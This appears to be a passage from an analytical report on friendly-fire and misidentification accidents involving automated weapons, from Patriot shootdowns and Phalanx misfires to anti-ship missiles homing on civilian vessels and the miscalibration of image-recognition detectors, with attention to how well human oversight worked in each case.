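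Ballistic missiles changed this, because engaging one is too fast and too complicated for a person to control each step. The Army used the automatic mode against Scuds in 1991 and became confident in it. Hawley calls the mode mostly all-or-none. Once it is on, the operator has few chances to correct a classification or redirect an engagement, and can do little but let the system continue or stop it.

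Operators also didn't know enough about when to stop the system. Army tests before 2003 had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the Army did not incorporate the finding into crew training or tactics. Developers assumed that operators would compensate for the software's mistakes and never tested whether they could. The Army's board of inquiry criticized the training for its "rote drills", and Hawley adds that the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. In his view, a system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

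In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very bad at this kind of work. They lose attention when nothing happens for hours, and when something does happen, they need time to understand it before they can intervene usefully. Long periods without an error also make them less inclined to check.

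Hawley's wider argument about trust and training fits the Tornado case better than a lapse in vigilance, in which a bored operator suddenly panics. Nothing in the British findings suggests that the crew was inattentive. They saw the symbol, queried it and followed their rules, but they had no reason to doubt the symbol and no other source to check it against.

Hawley isn't a neutral observer, since he had warned the Army about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper. He recalls that an investigator of the 2003 shootdowns told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened". But the British board also found that crews had learned to trust the system, and the Defense Science Board also thought that the largely automatic way of operating did not suit the war.

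Hawley is more pessimistic than the board about the remedy. Giving operators more control will help only if they can use it, and by 2017 he had come to think that reliable human supervision of a complex automated weapon was in many respects unreasonable to expect. He does not oppose automation. He writes that operators who distrust the system and interfere too much can also cause a failure during a mass missile attack. He wants crews to train at length on difficult cases so that they learn from experience when the system is reliable and when it needs checking.

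Hawley shares Ding's complaint about how the Army develops its systems, but he regards the 2003 shootdowns as "normal accidents" that were bound to happen eventually, a view Ding does not take of the Dhahran failure. The evidence only partly supports Hawley. No one could have predicted that radar interference and an ambiguous order would coincide near Karbala, but tests had revealed the misclassifications, and exercises had revealed the Mode 4 failures.

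### What changed afterwards

After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, took away their authority to fire even in self-defence. An Air Force controller then had to approve each shot individually. Hawley points out that there is often no time for this against a ballistic missile, so the order in effect took the Patriot out of the war. The order did no harm only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. The Air Force still had to authorize Patriot shots when Hawley wrote in 2017.

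Britain began to carry out the inquiry's recommendations for its own aircraft. The board asked for more research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail. The commander who reviewed the board's work also called for an IFF challenge and reply after every take-off, to reveal faults that ground checks had missed, and a change to the Tornado's equipment so that every type of IFF failure would trigger a cockpit warning. Either measure would have given the crew of ZG710 a chance to learn that their transponder was not replying.

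The US Army wrote new Patriot software and planned a larger command post for each battalion, where more people could follow the air situation before anyone fired. Previously, two people in a van had handled the engagement. Hawley's team observed the training for a trial of these changes in 2005 and 2006 and found that crews were completing the scheduled events without reaching the required performance. During the trial, simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them, such as lost tracks and failed network connections, were still "all-too-frequent". The Army's evaluators concluded that operators needed more training for the new software than the current standard provided.

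Later training included cases like those of 2003 and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change is that the Army now accepts that the system can be wrong. But in 2017 he reported that training had not become much longer, that the Army still routinely reassigned operators before they were fully proficient, and that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

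### The Red Sea in 2024 and Kuwait in 2026

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending the carrier Harry S. Truman against missiles and drones from Yemen's Houthi forces when it shot down one of the carrier's F/A-18s. Both crew members ejected and survived. A second missile from the cruiser passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another F/A-18. The ship's captain decided to fire, so the weapon was not selecting targets on its own, but several of the faults from 2003 recurred.

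The ship's crew had identified the first jet as a Houthi cruise missile. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that the ship's IFF had failed intermittently for some time and that the people on watch did not know it was down. The data link that shares aircraft positions was also unreliable. The ship had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land and restored it only shortly before the engagements. A Navy official said the IFF problem was not confined to cruisers and that contractors were correcting the software.

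The human errors were as serious. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the crew believed all friendly aircraft had already landed and had tagged the two jets "unknown". Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer responsible gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The investigators judged the captain's decision wrong given the information he had. The Navy's short public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), mentions only poor joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the strike group. It leaves out the equipment, including the faulty IFF, which might have identified both jets as friendly if it had worked.

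Much less is known about the three American F-15Es lost over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran. Ryan, in *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*, quotes Central Command's statement that Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. Central Command said at the time that the cause was under investigation. In September the Congressional Research Service listed the aircraft as friendly-fire losses, according to Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*. The Wall Street Journal's sources, cited in Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), blamed a single Kuwaiti fighter pilot who mistook the F-15Es for enemy aircraft and fired three missiles. If they are right, a person chose all three targets and no autonomous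 weapon was involved.

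## Automatic guns that fired at the wrong thing: Lohatla 2007 and the Phalanx

On 12 October 2007, during an army exercise at Lohatla in South Africa's Northern Cape, an anti-aircraft gun swung sideways and fired along a row of other guns, killing nine soldiers and wounding 15. The gun, an Oerlikon GDF-005, is a twin-barrelled 35 mm weapon that crews can aim by hand or through a computer. Some early coverage, such as The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007), raised the possibility of a software fault, but the official inquiry blamed a broken mechanical part. The Phalanx, an American naval gun that does select its own targets, provides clearer examples of automatic fire at the wrong object. One Phalanx hit a friendly battleship in 1991 and another shot down a friendly aircraft in 1996, but nobody died in either incident.

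### The burst at Lohatla

The fullest official account is the defence minister's statement to parliament, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007). Eight guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, and were to fire at ground targets 1,500 to 2,000 metres away. The crews had set them to manual mode, in which the crew aims the gun at the target and clamps the barrel in position. In electric mode the barrel moves, and a computer keeps it within limits the crew has set in advance.

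The gun at the right-hand end of the line had a stoppage. Technicians repaired it while the other guns kept firing, which was normal practice. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung all the way to the left, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 rounds in under a second. The gun was pointing along the line, so the burst hit people at all seven of the other guns.

The gun was in manual mode, so no sensor or software was choosing targets and it was not operating as an autonomous weapon. It failed in the last step of an engagement, when a weapon points and fires. The case is still relevant because an automatic gun turns its barrels with the same kind of machinery, and if that machinery fails, the gun can fire in the wrong direction even after selecting the right target.

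Accounts of the burst vary. In Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007), Lekota says it lasted one-eighth of a second, but firing 15 rounds in that time would require a rate of 7,200 rounds a minute from a single barrel, well above that of the six-barrelled Phalanx. "Under a second" is more plausible. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, gives eight shells in two seconds. The day after the accident, Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007), in *9 killed in army horror*, described a much longer burst, in which the gun fired hundreds of shells while an officer tried to stop it, until it had emptied two 250-round magazines. That conflicts with Lekota's account, in which each magazine held at most 137 rounds and the gun fired no more than 20.

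It is also unclear what ended the burst. The Register reported that the gun ran out of ammunition, while Lekota gave no reason. By his figures, nobody could have intervened, because even a soldier standing beside the gun would have had less than a second to notice that it was turning, understand the danger and reach a control.

### A software fault or a broken pin

The case for a software fault came mainly from Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on two upgrade programmes for the army's air-defence guns in the mid-1990s. He told ITWeb that he had seen a gun go out of control several times during firing trials. The testers had roped off the gun between steel poles to stop it from swinging, but it eventually knocked the poles down. Young had also heard that Oerlikon had warned that the gun was not designed for fully automatic control. South Africa automated its guns anyway,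 and an arms embargo meant it did so without Oerlikon's help. Young suspected that year-by-year funding had led to shortcuts in testing the upgrades.

According to Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, the board of inquiry instead found that the connection between the traverse gearbox, which turns the gun from side to side, and the selector lever for the hand drive had broken. The board's technical committee learned that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country and that the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board inspected the army's 48 guns of this type and found sheared pins in ten. The police investigation also ruled out software and human negligence, according to Engelbrecht.

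The mechanical explanation is better supported. Investigators examined the gun and found the same damage in about a fifth of the others, whereas Young had not examined it and was recalling trials from a decade earlier. The guns were also in manual mode, which makes a fault in the automatic aiming software less likely but doesn't rule out an electrical fault in the drives.

Young also told Engelbrecht that the gun's end-stops, which block it from turning outside a set arc and cut off its electrical and hydraulic power, were apparently not in place, which he considered negligent. The opposition politician Pieter Groenewald raised a similar question in Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*, since the gun also had static pins that were supposed to limit the area of fire. The broken connection may explain why the gun was able to swing, but not why nothing stopped it or why it kept firing once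 it had left its target.

The evidence that might settle this remained unpublished. Lekota had promised to make the results public, but in the Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008), his spokesman said the ministry was unlikely to release the whole report. A later minister, Lindiwe Sisulu, confirmed that the report was complete. Because of the "sensitivity of the incident", the chief of the defence force would tell her the findings in person if she asked. Kirsten's conference poster *Accident investigation* (2008) outlined how a technical committee had examined the failure, but engineers elsewhere have had no full public report to learn from.

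The board recommended redesigning the gun and having the army retest it before accepting it back into service. Ten damaged guns out of 48 suggest a common-mode failure, but the two days of firing did little to reveal it. Lekota said another battery had carried out the same exercise two days earlier, and all eight guns had fired between 500 and 800 rounds each without trouble.

### How the Phalanx chooses what to shoot

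The Phalanx defends a ship against missiles that have got past its other defences. It carries its own radars and a six-barrelled 20 mm gun on a single mounting. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) describes it as the only deployed weapon of its kind that can by itself search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage a target, then judge whether the target has been destroyed. In automatic mode it is therefore an autonomous weapon, although an operator can override it.

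The Phalanx's search radar scans the sky around the ship and filters out echoes from objects that aren't moving. A second radar then follows each possible target and measures its speed. In Block 1, a version that entered service in 1988, the software ranks the first six threats at about 9,100 metres and engages at about 3,600 metres, according to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers the distance between those two points in about 18 seconds, so an operator has roughly that long to notice a mistake before the gun opens fire.

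The gun fires 3,000 or 4,500 rounds a minute, depending on the version and setting. Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *MK-15 Phalanx CIWS* lists "closed-loop spotting" among the gun's features, which means that the radar tracks both the target and the outgoing rounds, and the software corrects the aim by the gap between them. The software also controls when the gun stops firing. The Block 1 version matches the length of each burst to the type of target, which saves ammunition for the next target.

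This method works well against a missile because few other things fly fast and low towards a warship. But a radar echo does not show whose aircraft it came from, and the early versions had no camera, so the crew had to protect friendly aircraft and ships by choosing when to switch the gun to automatic.

### Chaff between two American ships

On 25 February 1991, the battleship USS Missouri was off Kuwait, shelling Iraqi positions, with the frigate USS Jarrett nearby. Missouri launched chaff, clouds of thin metallic strips whose large radar echo draws missiles away from a ship. Jarrett's Phalanx was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff, and some of the rounds hit Missouri.

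The U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* places the burst during an attack by an Iraqi Silkworm anti-ship missile, which the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down. But according to The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, the Silkworm came before dawn, and Jarrett's gun did not fire because the missile was out of range. The gun fired in the afternoon, after another British ship, HMS Exeter, saw smoke on the shore and warned of a second missile. The smoke came from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up.

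If the later account is right, there was no missile when the Phalanx fired. A lookout's mistake led Missouri to launch chaff, and the gun shot at the chaff. The crew had put the gun in automatic mode because they expected missiles, which was sensible, but it meant that nobody had to approve the shot.

The Phalanx misclassified chaff, a decoy, as a threat. The Department of Defense says that the gun "malfunctioned" but doesn't say how. Chaff slows down almost immediately and then drifts with the wind, so software that looks for fast incoming objects ought to reject it. According to NavWeaps, the Phalanx distinguished small missile-like targets from nearby islands in 1977 tests, despite heavy jamming. But islands are easier to reject because they don't move, so those tests didn't guarantee that the gun would ignore drifting chaff.

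The Department of Defense describes the firing only as a "quick burst". NavWeaps says that the earliest version could fire bursts of 60 or 100 rounds, which would last 1.2 or 2 seconds at 3,000 rounds a minute. Neither account of the incident says what stopped the gun. The gun's own cease-fire logic is the most likely explanation, because a burst that short leaves a crew almost no time to react.

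Distance protected Missouri from a burst that could have killed people at 500 metres. The ships were two to three miles apart, and a Phalanx has an effective range of about 1,490 metres, although its rounds can travel 5,500. Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the ship after losing most of their energy. Three bounced off and left dents, and one went through thin metal and an empty guest berth.

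### The aircraft in front of the target

Five years later, on 4 June 1996, a Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6E attack aircraft during a planned exercise in good weather, about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii. The aircraft was towing a target past the ship. The crew were supposed to identify the aircraft, then find the target behind it and fire at that. Both airmen ejected, and a boat from Yugiri picked them up within minutes.

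Japanese officials first suspected a mechanical fault. *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (The Virginian-Pilot, 1996) reports that their investigation found the gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire before anyone had contacted the aircraft to confirm its position. The investigation also faulted the captain for missing the mistake. The failure was thus in the human check on whether the weapon had permission to fire.

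The investigation's conclusion is reasonable, but the setup made an early order to fire unusually dangerous. The radar detected both the aircraft and the target as objects approaching at the same speed, with the aircraft in front. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* gives the aircraft's speed as 340 knots, or about 175 metres per second. American officials said that the target was 2.5 miles behind, so it would have passed the ship about 23 seconds after the aircraft. A Japanese official said that the cable was only 100 metres long, which would reduce the gap to about half a second. The officer had time to wait and check if the cable was 2.5 miles long, but nobody could have relied on timing to separate the two if it was 100 metres.

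The gun fired 50 rounds a second. The aircraft's engines quickly caught fire and its hydraulics failed. It is not publicly known how long the burst lasted or whether the crew, the software or the aircraft's fall ended it. This time neither range nor ammunition limited the damage, since the aircraft was within effective range. The airmen survived because the rounds reportedly hit only the middle of the fuselage and the ejection seats worked.

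Later versions of the Phalanx have infrared and optical cameras, which The War Zone considers useful for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones. A camera would have shown Yugiri's crew an aircraft rather than a small target, if someone had looked at the picture before giving the order.

### Runaway fire

Paul Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons, compares an autonomous weapon that repeats an error to a "runaway gun", a defective machine gun that keeps firing after the gunner releases the trigger (Common Dreams, 2021). The gun will fire until it runs out of ammunition unless a soldier next to it breaks the ammunition belt, but nobody can do this when the weapon is remote or unreachable.

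Defense One (2015) applies the same reasoning to the Patriot. In 2003, American crews had physical access to their batteries and could disable them to prevent more shootdowns, whereas a malfunctioning weapon without a person in control might keep attacking until it ran out of ammunition or was destroyed. The general point is sound, but the example is weaker than it looks. Access helps only after someone realizes that the weapon is making a mistake, and the second Patriot shootdown came ten days after the first even though the crews had access.

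Even an operator beside the gun needs time to stop it. The earliest Phalanx holds 989 rounds and fires 3,000 a minute, while later versions hold 1,550 and fire 4,500 a minute, so a full magazine lasts about 20 seconds in either case. An alert operator could stop the gun before it fired most of those rounds. But the whole burst at Lohatla took less than a second, and Jarrett's probably took one or two. The soldiers and sailors beside those weapons were close enough to prevent a second burst but had too little time to stop the first.

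Limits set before the gun fires don't depend on anyone's reactions. On a training range, where every target lies in one direction, solid end-stops can keep the barrels from pointing at people. A ship needs to defend itself from nearly all sides, so restricting the Phalanx, which can turn about 150 degrees either way, to a narrow arc would leave gaps for missiles. Keeping friendly ships beyond the gun's effective range is more practical, as the dents in Missouri suggest.

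Ammunition is another limit, and the right choice depends on what lies beyond the target. The naval Phalanx fires solid metal rounds that fly on until they fall, which is usually acceptable over open sea. The US Army adopted a land version to shoot down rockets and mortar shells over bases in Iraq, where missed rounds could land on homes. That version fires explosive rounds that self-destruct in the air to reduce the danger to civilians and friendly troops.

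## Anti-ship missiles that homed on the wrong ship, 1988 and 2016

The Phalanx defends a ship at close range, but an anti-ship missile can fly a hundred kilometres or more, past the horizon, and then find a ship with its own radar. In December 1988 an American Harpoon missile struck an Indian freighter, the Jagvivek, during an exercise near Hawaii and killed a crewman. In July 2016 a Taiwanese sailor launched a Hsiung Feng III by mistake, and it hit a fishing boat and killed the captain. Both missiles found and homed on a ship as designed, but nobody had meant them to attack those ships.

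### How the missile finds a ship

Before launch, the crew enters the position where they expect the target to be. The missile flies there on inertial guidance, calculating its position from its own measured accelerations and turns, without any outside signal. Its seeker, a small radar in the nose, usually stays off for most of the flight because its transmissions would warn the target. Near the entered position, the seeker switches on and scans a search area. Once an echo meets the software's criteria, the seeker locks on and the missile steers towards it. *Hsiung Feng III*, a page in the missile database of CSIS, a Washington think tank, lists this combination of inertial guidance and final radar homing for the Taiwanese missile. The Harpoon works in much the same way. Because the missile carries its own radar transmitter, the crew doesn't have to guide it after launch.

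The search area has to be large because the target moves while the missile is in the air. The Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988) gives the Harpoon a nominal range of 65 miles and a speed of 684 miles per hour, so a flight to full range takes about 5.7 minutes. A ship moving at 15 knots covers 2.6 kilometres in that time. If the firing crew doesn't know which way the ship will turn, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 22 square kilometres, and errors in the missile's navigation make the area larger.

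The radius of that circle grows in proportion to the flight time, so doubling the flight time quadruples the area of sea to search. If other vessels are scattered at random, one to every 500 square kilometres, the chance that at least one is inside the circle is about 4% for the 5.7-minute flight and 16% for one twice as long. The chance would be much higher near a harbour or a shipping lane.

### Why a freighter can pass for a warship

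A simple radar seeker picks up too little detail to show a ship's outline. The width of its beam is roughly the distance multiplied by the wavelength and divided by the width of the antenna. A Harpoon is only 34 centimetres across, so its antenna has to be small. With a 30-centimetre antenna and a wavelength of 2 centimetres, the beam is about 670 metres wide at a distance of 10 kilometres, which is more than the length of any ship. Along the line of sight, echoes from points less than 150 metres apart merge if each radar pulse lasts a millionth of a second. With these illustrative values, a seeker would receive most ships as a single spot with a direction, a distance and a strength.

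The strength of an echo is a poor guide to what kind of ship returned it, because it depends on the ship's shape, material and angle to the radar as well as its size. A freighter's flat steel side can reflect much more energy than a warship facing the radar bow-on. Distance matters even more. An echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so the radar receives 16 times as much energy from a ship at 5 kilometres as from the same ship at 10. The software can correct for distance, which the radar measures, but not for the angle of a ship whose outline the radar can't resolve. Raising the threshold would exclude some small boats, but the missile would then ignore some warships too.

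If the seeker detects several ships, the software needs a rule for choosing among them. It could take the first echo above the threshold, the strongest echo, or the one nearest the expected position. Suppose a destroyer is where the crew expected it, and a large freighter is 3 kilometres closer to the missile. The first rule probably leads to the freighter, and so does the second if the freighter's echo is stronger. The third leads to the destroyer, unless the ships move so that the freighter is nearer the expected position. Neither navy's public account of its accident gives the rule its missile followed.

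Under all three rules, the missile will attack a civilian ship if it is the only ship in the search area and its echo is strong enough. The crew therefore has to make sure that the area contains only valid targets.

The US directive classifies a missile of this kind as semi-autonomous if the crew takes that precaution. Wood and colleagues count long-range anti-ship missiles among the autonomous weapons already in use, since the missile makes the final selection within limits that people set beforehand. Their classification fits these two accidents better, because no person selected either ship the missiles hit.

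### The Jagvivek, 1988

On 12 December 1988, during an exercise in the Pacific Missile Range northwest of the Hawaiian island of Kauai, an F/A-18 from the carrier USS Constellation fired a Harpoon missile at an old ship set aside for target practice. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Missile Kills Merchant Ship's Crewman*, the Navy had closed several thousand square miles of ocean to merchant ships. The freighter Jagvivek, bound for Singapore, was inside the closed area. In a statement quoted by Deseret News (1988), the Navy said the missile had passed close enough to the freighter's path for the seeker "to guide on it instead of the original target".

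The missile carried no explosive, which made the accident less destructive, but it still tore into the superstructure near the radio room, killed the crewman and collapsed part of the structure. At the reported speed, a 1,000-pound missile has about 21 megajoules of kinetic energy, roughly the energy in five kilograms of TNT.

The Los Angeles Times reported that both the hulk and the freighter were out of the pilot's sight at launch. A Navy spokesman did not know whether the pilot had seen the impact. Neither newspaper mentions an attempt to redirect or destroy the missile. Even with a working command link, the pilot would have needed to know that the seeker had locked on to the wrong ship, and would have had perhaps a minute or less left to act.

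Accounts of how the freighter got there conflict. The Navy said the freighter was in restricted waters, that a notice had gone out four days earlier, and that ships received regular warnings over marine radio. The ship may have left port before the notice reached it. Its captain, P.M. Mirchandani, told the Associated Press that the missile range had given him a course to steer and then, 40 minutes before the missile hit, told him he was clear of the area.

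Both accounts could be partly true. In 40 minutes a freighter moving at 15 knots covers 10 nautical miles, a distance the Harpoon would fly in about one minute. The range staff may have thought the ship was safely outside the area they were using when it was still within reach of a seeker looking for the hulk. The Navy spokesman said that crews normally searched thoroughly for ships and aircraft before firing, and he found it hard to believe that they had not done so this time, but a search shows only where ships are at the time it is made.

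If the captain was right, the Navy had been in radio contact with the freighter and still launched the missile. That would be a more serious failure than overlooking a stray ship, because one message to the carrier might have delayed the shot. The Navy promised to investigate his claim, but its findings do not appear to be public.

Deseret News gives the ship's length as 250 feet, and the Los Angeles Times gives it as 550 feet. The larger figure seems more likely for a freighter crossing the Pacific. At that length, the ship would have been longer than most frigates and may well have returned a stronger radar echo than the hulk.

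### The launch at Kaohsiung, 2016

On the morning of 1 July 2016, a 500-ton Taiwanese patrol ship was in the Zuoying naval harbour in Kaohsiung, waiting for examiners to come aboard and test the crew. The most detailed account is the inquiry report (*調查報告*) by the Control Yuan, the branch of Taiwan's government that investigates officials.

The ship had four Hsiung Feng III missiles. The crew attached training simulators to missiles 1 and 2 and left 3 and 4 live. The launch circuit needed connectors, plugs that carry the firing signal. Only the simulators should have had them, but a petty officer fitted them to all four missiles with no officer watching. His supervisor told him to enter two imaginary targets on the console, which was in combat mode, and then left the room.

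The petty officer practised the launch sequence alone at the console. He chose a mode in which several missiles reach the target at the same time, and the system automatically selected missiles 1 and 3, both in the port launcher. Missile 3 launched. The crew had put only one simulator on each side of the ship, so any pair from a single launcher would include a live missile.

On the day of the accident, Defense News (2016) reported that the sailor had switched the console from simulation to combat mode, citing an unnamed source in the defence ministry. The Control Yuan found instead that the console was still in combat mode when he began to practise. Its account is probably more reliable, since its investigators inspected the ship and held 83 questioning sessions.

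The petty officer had slept for about four hours, but his mistakes also had older causes. Until 2013, the examiners' scoring sheet stated that crews should carry out this check with simulators and in training mode, but later versions left that out. On two of the squadron's 12 ships, crews had connected live missiles for inspections over several years, and no examiner had corrected them. The navy also still had no drill manual for the missile nearly six years after starting to install it on ships of this class.

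A former commander of a ship of the same class blamed poor control of the launch key. The ministry replied that the Hsiung Feng III has no launch key, according to the Taipei Times' *Ministry seeks to debunk missile launch conspiracies* (2016). A key might have helped, but it would not have been a complete safeguard. In 1982 a Harpoon missile launched from the Danish frigate Peder Skram although nobody had activated its launch key. It flew 34 kilometres and exploded near empty holiday cottages, destroying four. The Danish navy investigated and blamed a technical malfunction.

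### An imaginary target and a real boat

The crew's mistakes explain the launch, but not why the missile hit a fishing boat. The Defense News source said the petty officer had entered a simulated target 40 nautical miles northwest of Zuoying, which was a real position at sea. DW's *Taiwan admits accidental missile launch* (2016) reported that the missile flew about 75 kilometres. It hit the boat southeast of the Penghu islands. A Taiwanese admiral, cited by CSIS, said the missile's targeting system had tracked the boat and made a direct hit. According to The War Zone's *Fishing Boat Hit by Accidentally Fired Taiwanese Supersonic Anti-Ship Missile*, the missile had homed on the vessel "just as it is designed to do".

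There was no real target, so any vessel the seeker found would have been the wrong one. The base rate in the earlier formula for the share of correct identifications was therefore zero, which makes that share zero however good the detector is.

The boat was a 60-ton trawler. The same ministry source told Defense News that it was made of carbon fibre and had a "low cross section", meaning it reflected little radar energy. He was surprised that the missile had hit it and called the weapon "very efficient". A navy that expects to fight small missile boats has reason to want a seeker sensitive enough to detect them, but such a seeker can also lock on to fishing vessels unless the software has some other way to exclude them.

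According to Pan's *Fisherman killed in missile mishap*, the missile went through the stern without exploding. It killed the captain and injured the three other people on board. The ministry said the impact did not set off the warhead because a fishing boat is lighter and weaker than a warship. The boat's light construction had no effect before the missile hit it.

The official response focused on the launch, and none of the Control Yuan's eight findings concerns the seeker. A court sentenced three navy men to prison terms of 14 months to two years, according to the Taipei Times' *Three jailed for deadly missile blunder* (2017). Chen reported in *MND explains cause of missile incident* that the navy promised to redesign the system to prevent accidental launches. This emphasis is understandable, since the launch should never have happened and the seeker had apparently not malfunctioned. But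 a better launch procedure would not protect a fishing boat from a missile that a crew deliberately fires at a nearby warship.

### Could anyone have stopped the missiles?

The Taiwanese crew could not destroy their missile in flight. The ministry told the Taipei Times that the navy installs a self-destruct mechanism only for formal military exercises, and the test in harbour did not count as one.

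There was also very little time. The Control Yuan puts the launch at 8:15. The ship's captain and the squadron commander were telephoning their superiors at 8:16, the navy set up an emergency centre at 8:17, and the navy's commander was in the operations centre at 8:18. By the navy's account, the missile hit the boat about two minutes after launch, so the navy was still organizing its response when the boat's captain died.

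A self-destruct command would have been more useful at Kaohsiung than near Hawaii. The Taiwanese launch was itself a mistake, so the crew could have destroyed the missile without knowing where it was or what was in its path. The American launch was deliberate, so an operator would have had no reason to destroy the missile unless they knew the seeker had locked on to the wrong ship.

Both seekers seem to have worked as built, but the missiles depended on the false assumption that only valid targets were in the area. Near Hawaii, the Navy had closed the area and probably searched it, but a freighter was still there. At Kaohsiung, nobody had any reason to check the sea around an imaginary target. Limiting where and how long a weapon may search can reduce this risk, but doesn't remove it if civilians are within those limits.

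In May 2020, a missile from the Iranian frigate Jamaran hit an Iranian support vessel, the Konarak, during an exercise in the Gulf of Oman and killed 19 sailors. The outcome resembles that of the Jagvivek accident, but the crew could also have aimed at the wrong ship, so the Konarak accident is weaker evidence of seeker error.

### Newer missiles that distinguish between ships

A missile can in principle identify a ship by more than the strength of its radar echo. It can detect the transmissions of a warship's radar, measure a ship's length with finer radar pulses, or compare a heat image with stored pictures. Each method can fail, because a warship can turn off its radar, a freighter can be as long as a destroyer, and image recognition can make mistakes in conditions missing from its training data.

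Wood and colleagues give the American Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) as an example of a weapon that can select specific targets within a group of ships. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed the missile, and Lockheed Martin makes it. Wood and colleagues report no tests of this ability, and there appear to be no public figures for how often the missile picks the right ship. A navy has good reason to keep such results secret, so their absence doesn't mean the claim is false, but outsiders cannot check it.

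Even a hit on the target ship would be weak evidence that a missile can tell its target from other ships. It shows that the missile can find and follow a ship, which the Harpoon could already do in 1988. Testing discrimination would require a second ship of similar size near the target, trials from different angles and distances, and a count of how often the missile homed on the wrong ship.

Some newer missiles can also receive corrections in flight. The Harpoon Block II+, which the US Navy tested against a moving ship in November 2015, has a data link for updating the target's position if it moves after launch. Updates could also help keep the missile away from a freighter, provided someone has spotted the freighter, the link still works and there is time to send one.

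## Image recognition that fails outside its training conditions

Older anti-ship missiles pick out a ship's radar echo using rules that engineers wrote. Some newer weapons instead recognize targets in camera images, using software trained on labelled pictures of targets such as tanks and ships. This software can be very accurate on images similar to its training images but much less accurate on others, such as pictures of the same vehicles under a net or from a different height. It also gives each identification a confidence score, which can be high even when the identification is wrong.

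### From pixels to a label

An image is a grid of numbers that record brightness or heat. A detector is software that finds objects in images, usually by passing these numbers through a neural network, a long series of simple calculations with millions of adjustable values. During training, developers give the network pictures in which people have drawn a box around each object and named it. An algorithm then changes the values little by little so that the network's boxes and names come closer to the human ones, without anyone writing rules about features such as tracks or turrets.

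The network's early calculations pick out edges and patches of contrast, and later ones combine these into larger patterns. For many positions in the image, the network outputs the corners of a box that may contain an object and a raw number for each category it has learned. One common formula turns each raw number *z* into a score by dividing e^*z* by the sum of e^*z* over all the categories, so the scores add up to 1. If the raw numbers are 6 for "tank", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "background", the score for "tank" is 0.98. The software then discards duplicate boxes and those that score below the threshold.

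A score of 0.98 for "tank" means only that the number for "tank" was much higher than the numbers for the other two categories, not that there is a 98% chance the object is a tank. An excavator could produce the same three numbers if its tracks resemble a tank's and the network has never learned a category for excavators.

*Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) explains that a detector can produce hundreds of detections from one image, each with its own score. But *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that an object the network misses has no score. A high score for a tank therefore does not show whether the detector has missed the people standing beside it.

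### Confidence and accuracy

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detection under changed conditions, gives the example of a detector that is correct in about 80% of the detections it scores at 0.8. To measure calibration, testers group detections by score and compare each group's average score with the share that are correct. If 200 detections score about 0.9 and 150 of them are correct, the gap is 15 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

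Neural networks are often poorly calibrated even in familiar conditions. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026), a study of detecting people with heat cameras, cites Guo and colleagues' finding that deep networks are systematically overconfident. Distribution shift, a difference between the training data and what the system meets in use, makes the problem worse. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), researchers trained a network on two collections of images of the digits 0 to 9 and tested it on a third. The calibration error rose from about 1.5 points on the familiar collections to about 16 on the new one.

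Developers can correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which means dividing all the raw numbers by a constant before computing the scores. Dividing the numbers in the example by 2 lowers the score for "tank" from 0.98 to 0.82. But "tank" still has the highest score, so if the object is an excavator, the label is still wrong.

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) found a similar limit in tests on foggy street scenes. A different recalibration method made the detector's confidence scores match its accuracy more closely, but fog still made it worse at locating objects. The developers had also set their thresholds on images from familiar conditions, which gives no guarantee about how many objects the detector will miss in fog. They would normally need labelled images from the new conditions to choose the right correction, but nobody can label images of a battlefield while the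 drone is already flying over it.

### The Air Force test of 2021

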